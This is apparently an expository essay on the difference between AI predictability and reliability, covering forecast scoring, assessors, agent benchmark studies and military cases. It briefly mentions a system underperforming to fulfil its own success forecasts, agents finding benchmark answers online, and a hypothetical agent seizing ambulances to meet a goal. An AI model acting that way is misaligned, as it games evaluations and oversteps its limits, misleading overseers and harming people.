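A deterministic machine's behavior may also be impossible to reproduce outside the laboratory. Suppose that when two aircraft arrive together, the battery tracks whichever radar echo it receives first. Testers who replay a recording will get the same result each time. If the two pilots fly the same exercise again, a difference of a few thousandths of a second may change which aircraft the battery tracks.

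Prediction also has mathematical limits, which Blanchard and colleagues trace back to the 1950s. Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. His theorem doesn't rule out deciding this for a particular program, and an engineer can easily do so for the battery's firing rule. But it means that someone who has a program's code still may not be able to predict its behaviour. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, debated the predictability of such machines in 1960. Samuel maintained that people put in everything that comes out of a machine, but even if he was right, they may have done so without knowing it.

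Observers often have only a learned system's past behaviour from which to predict its decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what they can infer from it. Two systems with different internal models of the world may make the same decisions in every case so far but different ones after the environment changes. The paper calls a system weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. In its example of a medical AI, observers can rule out neither treatment decision in one changed environment, because either could look best to the system, depending on which model it has learned.

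### Scoring the forecaster

A probability forecast cannot be right or wrong on a single occasion unless it is 0% or 100%. Over many occasions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. Events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 90% probability happen nine times in ten.

Calibration is necessary for a good forecast but far from sufficient. Suppose the airfield uses drones to deliver supplies and makes 100 flights, 50 in calm air and 50 in strong wind. In calm air 48 arrive, and in strong wind 12 do, for a total of 60. An officer named Adams gives every flight a 60% chance of arriving. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show that flights are much more likely to arrive in calm air than in strong wind.

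The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For Adams, 60 flights have a gap of 0.4 and 40 have a gap of 0.6, so he scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Two other officers, Brook and Cole, look at the wind before they forecast.

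| Officer | Forecast in calm air | Forecast in strong wind | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Brook | 96% | 24% | 0.11 |
| Cole | 70% | 50% | 0.18 |

Brook is calibrated and can tell the flights apart. Cole can also tell them apart but is too timid in both directions, so he is badly calibrated and still beats Adams. The score separates into three parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − discrimination

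Here p is the overall success rate. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of the flights that received it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those success rates and p. All three officers' scores start from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination lowers Brook's and Cole's scores by 0.13 each, and poor calibration raises Cole's by 0.07.

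The difference matters when the commander has to decide which flights to cancel. If she grounds the drones whenever Brook forecasts a 24% chance of success, she avoids 38 of the 40 failures but loses 12 of the 60 deliveries. Adams's forecasts don't help her choose between flights.

A low Brier score can also mislead. If a machine succeeds 99% of the time, an officer who always predicts a 99% chance of success scores about 0.01, even if he has no idea when the machine will fail. His score is low because failures are rare. To find out whether a forecaster knows anything about particular cases, one has to compare his score with the score he would get by always predicting the overall success rate.

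### What to predict, who predicts, and from what

The research programme Predictable AI focuses on such forecasts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out the framework, proposes that people should usually forecast "validity indicators" instead of trying to foresee everything a system will do. Validity indicators are measurable results, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a journey ends safely or how long it takes. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know before setting off whether she will arrive, but doesn't need a list of every steering movement.

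The framework defines a system's unpredictability relative to a set of forecasters:

Q = min E[S(f(x), v)], taken over all f in F

Here x is the information about the case, v is the result, f(x) is the forecast, and S is a score such as Brier's. E is the average over the cases that the system meets. F is the set of forecasting methods that fit a given budget of data, time and computing power. Q is the average score of the best method in F. If F contains only officers who give every flight the same probability, the airfield's drones have an unpredictability of 0.24. If the officers may also look at the wind, the figure falls to 0.11, although the drones are unchanged.

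*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula with one variable can predict how each will perform. Predicting two others requires both variables. Such formulas can't predict when the last two will fail. A buyer who sees only the average has no reason to prefer any of the six.

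Even the best possible forecaster may not reach a Brier score of zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best score is 0.21, because the flips are random. For a deterministic system, the best score is zero if F includes every computable function, but finding the function that achieves it may take more computing power than anyone has.

A system's behaviour can also be easy to predict when its results are not. If a program labels every mushroom "edible", anyone can predict its next answer, but predicting its next mistake requires knowing which mushrooms are poisonous, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. The landmine is similar, since the hard part is predicting who will walk across the field.

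In this framework, the forecaster can be a person, the system itself, or a separate model trained on the system's record, called an assessor. For the battery, the lieutenant could make the forecast, the battery could show a confidence figure on its screen, or a program trained on the logs of past engagements could serve as the assessor. They may forecast before the system acts or after it has produced an output that nobody has used yet. Forecasting is easier after the output, but waiting is of little use when the output is a missile launch, which cannot be held back for review.

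The evidence for assessors is encouraging on fairly simple tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes how Burnell and colleagues forecast whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a competition. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453, using the overall success rate gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A model that also used all the recorded features of each task scored 0.148, and one that used only three of them (the reward's size, distance and vertical position) did almost as well, at 0.154.

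In another experiment, researchers used an assessor to predict when four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would fail at reformatting data. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122 against the assessor's 0.125 to 0.144. But the assessor could be used to reject cases before running the model, which has to run to produce a confidence score. Rejecting the cases with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

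Another reason for caution about self-assessment is that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts of its own success may do worse at the task to make those forecasts come true. People's ratings of a question's difficulty predict language models' errors quite well, but people make poor use of those ratings when they decide which answers to reject.

Forecasts can make an unreliable machine useful. The framework defines a validity envelope as the largest set of cases in which the system's expected performance is high enough and the forecaster's error is low enough. If the commander requires 90% success and a Brier score below 0.05, the drones' envelope is flights in calm air, where 96% arrive and Brook's Brier score is 0.04.

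*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It acknowledges that the two must be balanced, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. How much performance to give up depends on whether the operator has an alternative. A commander who can send a truck on windy days may well prefer a less capable drone whose failures she can foresee. But a lieutenant gains little from knowing that his air-defence battery will probably miss if a missile is ten seconds away and he has no other defence.

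Follow-up work has turned the proposal into measurements. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores language models together with their assessors, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, so a developer can improve the pair by improving either one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) discusses several ways to predict whether a system will succeed on a given task, including comparing the task's demands with an estimate of the system's capabilities.

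AI agents are harder to forecast because they take many steps, and an early mistake may or may not matter. Researchers often score these forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. Among the officers, Adams scores 0.5, while Brook and Cole both score about 0.88 because AUROC depends only on how they rank the risks, not on calibration.

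*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of uncertainty across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. None had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the task, and none had reached 0.70 by 90% of the way through. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, jumped to 0.85 only when the task was complete. Combining the measures did not help. An operator who relied on them would usually learn of a failure only after the work was finished.

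Even a good score may come from solving an easier problem than the operator's. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines 3,492 attempts by seven models to fix software faults; 994 of the attempts failed. A forecaster could do well on the whole collection by recognising difficult faults or weak models, yet be unable to tell good attempts at the same fault from bad ones. The study therefore also compares attempts at the same fault with each other. This comparison is closer to the operator's situation, because he has usually chosen the task and the model already.

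Forecasters with access to a system's internal workings may predict failures sooner. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. A simple statistical predictor takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, from the latest 40 steps. In the early and middle parts of a task, it predicts the outcome more accurately than always guessing the more common outcome would. The study counts an alarm as actionable only if it comes before the point of no return. An operator who sees only the robot's arm has no access to those activations and would depend on the developer to build the alarm.

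## Why a predictable machine may be unreliable, and a reliable one unpredictable

A machine can be easy to predict and still be bad at its job, because knowing when it will fail does not make it fail less often. One that is good at its job can also be hard to predict.

### Four machines

An airliner's autopilot holding altitude in calm air is both reliable and predictable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) counts autopilots among the rule-based systems that often improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones.

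A clock that is always ten minutes slow is predictable but unreliable, because it never performs its specified function of showing the right time. Its owner adds ten minutes and catches her train, but a guest who doesn't know about the fault misses his. Software can have faults like this too. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Presumably nobody had foreseen the failure, but once it had happened, people could have predicted that the next aircraft with the same software would fail at the same line.

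A strong chess engine can be relied on to beat its owner's neighbour, even though the owner cannot predict its moves. If she could foresee every move, she could play as well as it does. *FlyAI* (2024) describes unpredictability in AI as people's inability to foresee a system's actions even when they know its goal. The owner has outcome predictability without process predictability, the reverse of the ICRC's landmine example.

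Some machines are neither reliable nor predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. The airline knows that some customers will get the wrong answer, but not which ones.

The chess engine's owner can safely let it surprise her because the rules of chess exclude every move she would object to. The engine can act only within the game, so the worst it can do is lose. No such rules limit an agent that must get supplies to an outpost by Thursday. It may succeed every week by means that nobody foresaw, and those may at some point include taking a hospital's ambulances.

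### Equal failure rates, unequal control

Suppose the airfield has to choose between two machines, A and B, that identify approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each gets 5% of them wrong. A is wrong about every helicopter and right about everything else, and helicopters make up 5% of the traffic. B makes its mistakes at random, so no one can predict which aircraft it will get wrong. The lieutenant has time to check 5% of the aircraft, and his checks are always right.

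With A, he checks the 50 helicopters among the 1,000 aircraft and corrects all 50 of A's mistakes. With B, he may as well choose 50 aircraft at random. On average they will include 2.5 of B's mistakes, and the other 47.5 will go uncorrected, so his work reduces B's failure rate only from 5% to 4.75%.

If B fails at rate p and the lieutenant checks a share c of the cases, the remaining failure rate is p(1 − c). To cut B's failure rate to 1%, he would have to check 80% of the aircraft. With A, every check of a helicopter removes a mistake, so the remaining rate is p − c until it reaches zero. He could cut A's failure rate to 1% by checking 4% of the aircraft.

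The two machines also differ in how well anyone can forecast their mistakes. A perfectly informed forecaster gives A a 100% chance of misidentifying each helicopter and no chance of misidentifying anything else, for a Brier score of 0. For B, the best she can do is to put the chance of a mistake at 5% every time. Her score is then

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

This figure matches the 4.75% above only because the share of aircraft the lieutenant can check happens to equal B's failure rate.

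Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between two models of equal accuracy. If a model fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, developers can debug it and put guardrails around those tasks. They cannot do this if it fails on different tasks each time.

The pattern in A's errors helps the lieutenant only if it is identifiable. If nobody had noticed A's trouble with helicopters, he would choose his checks at random with A too, and 4.75% of the aircraft would still get the wrong label. A fault can be hard to find even if it recurs every time. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that even "frozen" AI systems, which no longer learn, can be unpredictable, because an almost imperceptible change in the input may change the output abruptly. Still, the lieutenant will probably see A's pattern after the fifth misidentified helicopter, whereas B's errors have no pattern.

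B has an advantage of its own when the operator can run it again. Rabanser and colleagues recommend distinguishing errors that a retry can correct from persistent blind spots. If B's mistakes are independent from one run to the next, the lieutenant can run it three times on each aircraft and take the majority answer. At least two of the three runs are wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

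The operator gets this improvement without checking anything himself. Repetition would not help with A, which would give the same wrong answer about a helicopter all three times. The runs must also be independent, and the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested suggest that this should not be assumed. Repetition works only for steps that the operator can repeat, such as identifying an aircraft before firing, and not for the firing itself.

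### How the confusion arises

People use both "reliable" and "predictable" to mean "consistent". The ICRC quotes a dictionary definition of reliability as being trustworthy or "performing consistently well". Without the word "well", the definition would fit the slow clock.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency separately from its success. They run the agent several times on each task and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

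Experts also confuse reliability with predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) presents a glossary of terms from a panel of specialists in fields including medicine, aerospace and defence. Its entry on predictability correctly distinguishes it from reliability because "failing could be predictable". But the same entry describes predictability as largely how accurately an AI performs its task and, in an evident slip, defines *un*predictability as the ability to predict what an AI will do.

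People merge reliability and predictability further when they talk about trust. Someone who trusts a colleague expects her to get the job done in roughly the expected way, and seldom needs to separate the two expectations. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises a UN webinar at which two panelists defined trust. One called it "confidence in the reliability of a system" in its intended use, and the other called it the perception that a system "will reliably perform as expected". The second definition combines reliability and predictability. RUSI, a British defence think tank, separates them somewhat better, describing trust as holding certain expectations of an AI's behaviour and adding that it does not depend only on performance and reliability.

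Official texts often pair "predictability" with "reliability". The ICRC distinguishes the two, but also names them together as essential to military command and control and to compliance with humanitarian law. A commander does need both, but an officer who often sees them together may start to read them as one requirement. According to a 2022 international standard cited in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, predictability enables "reliable assumptions" about a system. Here "reliable" describes the assumptions, and a person can make reliable assumptions about a clock that is always ten minutes slow, even though it always shows the wrong time.

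The most tempting error is to think that because a machine has repeatedly succeeded in familiar conditions, we can predict how it will do in new ones. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it meant to them to feel able to predict an AI system. One expected that with experience it "would become more and more predictable to me". This is often true, which makes the exceptions easy to miss. A lieutenant who has watched a machine identify 500 aircraft over the winter knows how well it does in winter. He will feel that he knows the machine, but he may know nothing about how it does in spring, when flocks of geese cross the radar.

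According to Richard, a panelist at the UN webinar similarly said that accuracy on a test set is not enough for predictability, which requires anticipating how a weapon will function across all the expected circumstances of use. Holland Michel goes further in a UNIDIR announcement, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for machine A's trouble with helicopters, but it is fairer as a warning about failures that an operator has not encountered yet.

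### What each mistake costs

An army that treats predictability as reliability may field a machine because its behaviour is familiar. Suppose that soldiers who clear mines have used the same metal detector for years. They can predict that it will stay silent over a plastic mine with hardly any metal in it, but the mine can still kill them unless they have another way to find it. Likewise, the lieutenant reduced A's failures to zero only because he had time to check the helicopters. If he is too busy, A will fail 5% of the time however well he knows its weakness.

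Familiarity may also stop people from checking. Horowitz and colleagues report that people are slow to trust information from a machine, but once they believe it works, they become more willing to defer to it, even against evidence that it is wrong. Army investigators found this habit among Patriot air-defence crews, who shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War in 2003. The Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

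Such habits can spread from one person to another. At the UN webinar, a panelist used "trust by proxy" to describe junior leaders who watch their peers and superiors instead of assessing a system themselves. Richard reports this as a concern about too little trust, but copying can spread too much trust just as easily. If a respected captain never checks the screen, his lieutenants may stop checking it too.

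The opposite mistake is to reject a reliable machine because its methods are surprising. Suppose a planning program sends supply convoys on odd detours and loses one convoy in 100, while the officers' usual routes lose three in 100. A commander who rejects the program because she doesn't understand its routes will lose, on average, two more convoys in every 100.

The evidence that people make this mistake is indirect. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after each made a mistake. But those people were reacting to errors, not to surprising successes. They also cite a survey by Schneider and MacDonald, in which ground controllers who direct air support tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to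 drones. Other military personnel dispute that finding. Even if it is correct, it is weak evidence about attitudes to machines that choose their own actions, because a remote pilot flies the drone.

The commander still has a good reason to ask about the detours. The program may be sending convoys through a refugee camp because the enemy does not shoot at them there. She can prevent this without predicting every turn, by forbidding certain roads and letting the program choose among the rest. Its routes may still surprise her, but like the chess engine's moves, they will stay within limits she has accepted.

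### Does predictability belong to reliability?

The ICRC says that a system can be predictable without being reliable, or the reverse. Its definitions of reliability are not entirely consistent, though. One is functioning as intended "without failures (malfunctions) or unintended effects", and a shorter one is how often a system fails. The ICRC calls a landmine highly reliable if it always detonates under a certain weight, but this fits only the shorter definition, because a mine that kills a child has had an unintended effect.

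Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as part of reliability. They assess AI agents on consistency, robustness (how well an agent copes with changes in wording or conditions), predictability and safety, and average the first three into an overall reliability score. They argue that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long cared about more than the failure rate, because a system that fails in expected ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This is not always true, since a machine that fails at random once in a million times is preferable to one that predictably fails every other time.

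Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that the classical definition of reliability applies directly to AI agents. That definition requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent that browses the web may meet almost any page or instruction, and it may reach the right result by an unsafe route. They therefore offer their scheme as a "working operationalization", a way to start measuring, rather than a new definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) draws on their dimensions and adds recoverability (whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time).

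This might be only a dispute about words if everyone measured the same thing. But the predictability in this scheme is not the operator's. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether the agent itself can recognise when it is likely to fail. They have it state its confidence after it finishes a task, and they subtract the resulting Brier score from 1. Suppose that A is unaware of its blind spot and always states 100% confidence, while B always states 95%. The two machines then score as follows:

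| Measure | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases it gets right | 95% | 95% |
| Best Brier score for an outside forecaster (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Outcome consistency (higher is better) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Predictability from stated confidence (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.9525 |

B is slightly more predictable than A by the last measure, although the lieutenant can foresee all of A's mistakes and none of B's. In the scheme, this difference falls under consistency rather than predictability.

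The scores are also meant to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent can do only 10% of its tasks, but it always succeeds at the same 10%, in the same way, even under changed conditions, and always correctly identifies which ones it got right. Its overall reliability score could be a perfect 1. The agent would serve a user who gave it only the tasks it can do, but a buyer who saw the score without the success rate would be badly misled.

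The choice of definition therefore affects what a buyer gets. If a contract sets a minimum for the overall score, a developer can compensate for poor robustness by making the agent better at stating its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because good scores elsewhere could hide rare catastrophes. There is a similar case for leaving out the operator's foresight, since a good average could hide that he has no idea which cases to check.

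Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether acceptable test results are enough to make an AI system lawful when nobody can explain its outcomes. They may be enough if predictability matters only as part of reliability. If it is a separate requirement, a commander with excellent test results must still be able to foresee what a particular attack will do. The ICRC is closer to the second view, because it says commanders will find it difficult to meet their legal obligations if they cannot foresee the consequences of activating a weapon.

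Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, wants armed forces to shift their attention from the reliability of the model to "cognitive fit" within teams of people and machines. Machines A and B give this some support, because the gap between no failures and 4.75% came from what the lieutenant could do with each machine. But the lieutenant also needs each machine's failure rate on its own to know how much checking to do. Separate figures for the machine's failures and the operator's forecasts would give him both kinds of information.

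### Whom the machine should surprise

One might object that armed forces want their machines to be unpredictable. *FlyAI*, which proposes feeding a living fly's responses into an AI's decisions, says a less predictable system "is deemed to be safer". It mentions hackers who worked out how certain AI systems operate by finding the seed of their random number generators.

In that example, the machine has to be unpredictable to an attacker but can still be predictable to its operator. An engineer can give the sentry robot's seed to the lieutenant and keep it from intruders. Even when the operator cannot know the machine's next choice, she can approve the options. Suppose a convoy picks one of two roads by tossing a coin. Neither the enemy nor the commander knows which road it will take, so the enemy does not know where to lay an ambush, but the commander knows that both roads avoid the village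 and how long each takes.

Knowledge of a machine's faults sometimes helps both the operator and the enemy. If the enemy learns that machine A mistakes hostile helicopters for friendly ones, he will send more helicopters. Suppose helicopters rise from 5% to 30% of the traffic. The lieutenant can still check only 5% of the aircraft, so A now fails in 25% of cases. B's mistakes have nothing to do with the type of aircraft, so its failure rate stays at 4.75%. A known fault is an advantage to the lieutenant only while he can check all the aircraft it affects, so he has good reason to keep it secret until an engineer repairs it.

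Surprising even an enemy can be dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. Borrie (2023), in *Strategic Technologies*, recommends that nuclear-armed states improve "strategic predictability", in part by clarifying or restricting what they do with new capabilities. Horowitz and colleagues describe reports that the Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an American first strike killed the country's leaders. Such a system can deter only an enemy who knows about it and expects it to work. A government that kept it completely secret would risk an accidental launch without deterring anyone.

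## What tests of AI agents show

Machines A and B are imaginary, and their failures were simplified to suit the arithmetic. Researchers have to run real AI agents on the same tasks repeatedly to learn how they fail. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models released over about two years. The newer agents were far better at their tasks but only somewhat more reliable, in the study's broad sense of the word.

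### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and report the share it completes in a single run. Suppose that an agent that orders the airfield's supplies completes 90% of its test orders, and the commander needs it to work on eight mornings in a row. If every order has the same 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of eight successes is

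0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The probability of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 100%. Researchers call this measure pass@k, and they call the probability that all k tries succeed pass^k. A programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works can use pass@k. The commander needs pass^k because her agent sends real trucks. The pass^k calculation also applies to a single task with eight steps if every step must succeed.

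The 43% assumes that the agent may fail on any order. It might instead always complete nine kinds of order and never the tenth.

| How the agent fails | One try | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on any order | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always on the same tenth of orders | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both agents score about 90% on a single run of the benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore advises the US standards agency that nobody should present single-run results as proof of reliable capability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review from September 2026, sets a stricter test, in which an agent should succeed on all k tries, leave stored data in the correct state each time, and cause no side effects.

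### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps of web browsing, calculation or file reading. The study used 165 of them. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

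The consistency score has three equally weighted parts. The first is the outcome score from the previous section, which gives a task 0.36 if the agent completes it in four runs out of five and 0.04 if it completes it in three. Using only five runs slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent, because one with a 50% chance of success averages 0.2 instead of 0. The second part compares which actions the agent took in each run and in what order. The third measures how much its use of time, money and computing varies.

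For robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and divided the new success rate by the old one, with a maximum score of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They did this in separate tests:

- They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into a fifth of the agent's calls to its tools.
- They renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times.
- They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and small mistakes.

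The predictability score is the one from the previous section, based on the agent's stated confidence. The study also reports calibration and AUROC separately.

To assess safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

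where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent with medium violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.98, and so does one with severe violations in 2%. The commander would want to know which of the two she had, so she should also look at the frequency and severity figures, which the study reports separately.

### How far reliability rose

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87. Averages for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents show where the difference comes from.

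| Average score | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability (1 − Brier score) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tasks without a violation | 85% | 97% |

Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability, but much of that may reflect accuracy. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task gets a predictability score of 0.43 if it succeeds 30% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although it is no better at identifying its failures in the second case. AUROC avoids this problem. By that measure, the most accurate agents are only slightly better than the least accurate ones, and neither group scores far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

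The overall score may therefore exaggerate the improvement. But the improvement is arguably large, since the lowest-scoring agent is 0.31 short of 1 and the highest is only 0.13 short. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

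The detailed results are more useful to an operator than the overall score. For most models on τ-bench, the answers an agent was most confident in were no more likely to be right than answers chosen at random, so an operator can't use these confidence scores to decide what to check. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some did much worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Agents also tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

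In 2024 *Nature* published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. Newer evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues find that larger models are generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but that smaller ones are often at least as consistent. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark.

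The first version of the study reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but its formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The corrected scores, for a slightly different set of models, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, scores 0.80, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time.

### Raising the required success rate

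METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, measures their abilities in time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the example shows how much a claim about an agent's abilities depends on the success rate required.

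If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, as in the exponential formula for machines, a 50% chance of completing a task of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% chance at about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that, so a constant failure rate does not explain the results. The model presumably also fails some fairly short tasks that are hard for reasons other than length. Neither horizon shows whether the model would succeed again at a task it has completed once, because an 80% average across tasks could come from either pattern in the supply agent's table.

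A success rate of 80% may be enough for a coding assistant if a programmer reviews its work. For an agent that acts alone where mistakes have serious consequences, Rabanser and colleagues think that unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. By the rule for failure-free tests, an agent would have to pass about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it reaches 99.9%, and about 300,000 to show that it reaches 99.999%. Even if an agent passed all 825 trials in five runs of GAIA's 165 questions, and repeated runs counted as independent, the testers could claim only a failure rate below about 0.4%.

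### From the benchmark to the field

These figures all come from benchmarks and do not measure how often agents fail in actual use. An airline could not tell from an agent's 97% score for following the rules on τ-bench how often that agent would break them with real customers. The same agent's scores also differ considerably between the two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, and they did not test deliberate attacks. Where they could, they used the setting that makes a model's output least random, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also found that agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers, for instance on websites that hosted them, and closed three such routes before the final tests. Princeton University calls the earlier results preliminary.

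The study argues that its tests could have given early warning of several publicised failures by real agents. This is weak evidence that the tests predict failures, because the researchers matched the failures to their measures after the failures had happened.

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, calculating an agent's failure rate in the field requires defining a failure, recording each one, and recording the agent's exposure, such as the number of tasks, hours or tool calls. Without exposure, a hundred incidents could mean either that the agent fails often or that it is used heavily. The review finds that people rarely record exposure.

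Companies testing self-driving cars in California report each time a car leaves autonomous mode and how many miles their cars drive. The review analyses 479 of these events at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The number of events per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI but showed no clear trend at Zoox. At Waymo it seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied more than they would have if the events were independent. Once the review allowed for this, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. The data are old, and leaving autonomous mode is not a crash, but benchmark scores could not have shown whether the cars were improving on the road.

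A field record also goes out of date. If a developer changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the earlier evidence may no longer apply, so the review recommends testing the affected parts again.

The review's two additional dimensions, recoverability and governability, concern what people can do once an agent is at work. Measures of recoverability include how long people take to detect a failure and repair the damage, and how often they can restore the earlier state. If the supply agent orders the wrong part, a clerk may be able to cancel the order until the truck reaches the front. Governability includes whether people can trace where a stored piece of information came from and delete it.

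Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the review also counts a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person when the evidence is insufficient as a success. A supply agent that referred a tenth of its orders to a clerk would lose marks on a benchmark that gave credit only for completed orders, but the commander might well prefer that agent.

If she uses a second agent built on the same model to check the first, both may miss the same errors. The review cites experiments in which such agents tended to fail together, much as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. If each agent misses 5% of errors, the pair may miss far more than the 0.25% expected if they failed independently.

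### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

How much another attempt helps depends on how much of the error is the same each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two parts with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Suppose a convoy needs 10 trucks. One planning agent always plans for 14, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 16. Another plans for 6 or 14 with equal probability. Its average is 10, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16 and its mean squared error is also 16.

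An officer who notices that the first agent habitually requests four trucks too many can subtract four from every request, but asking the agent again won't help. She can't correct a single request from the second agent, but she can average many of them to get a number close to ten.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first planner and 1 for the second. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave.

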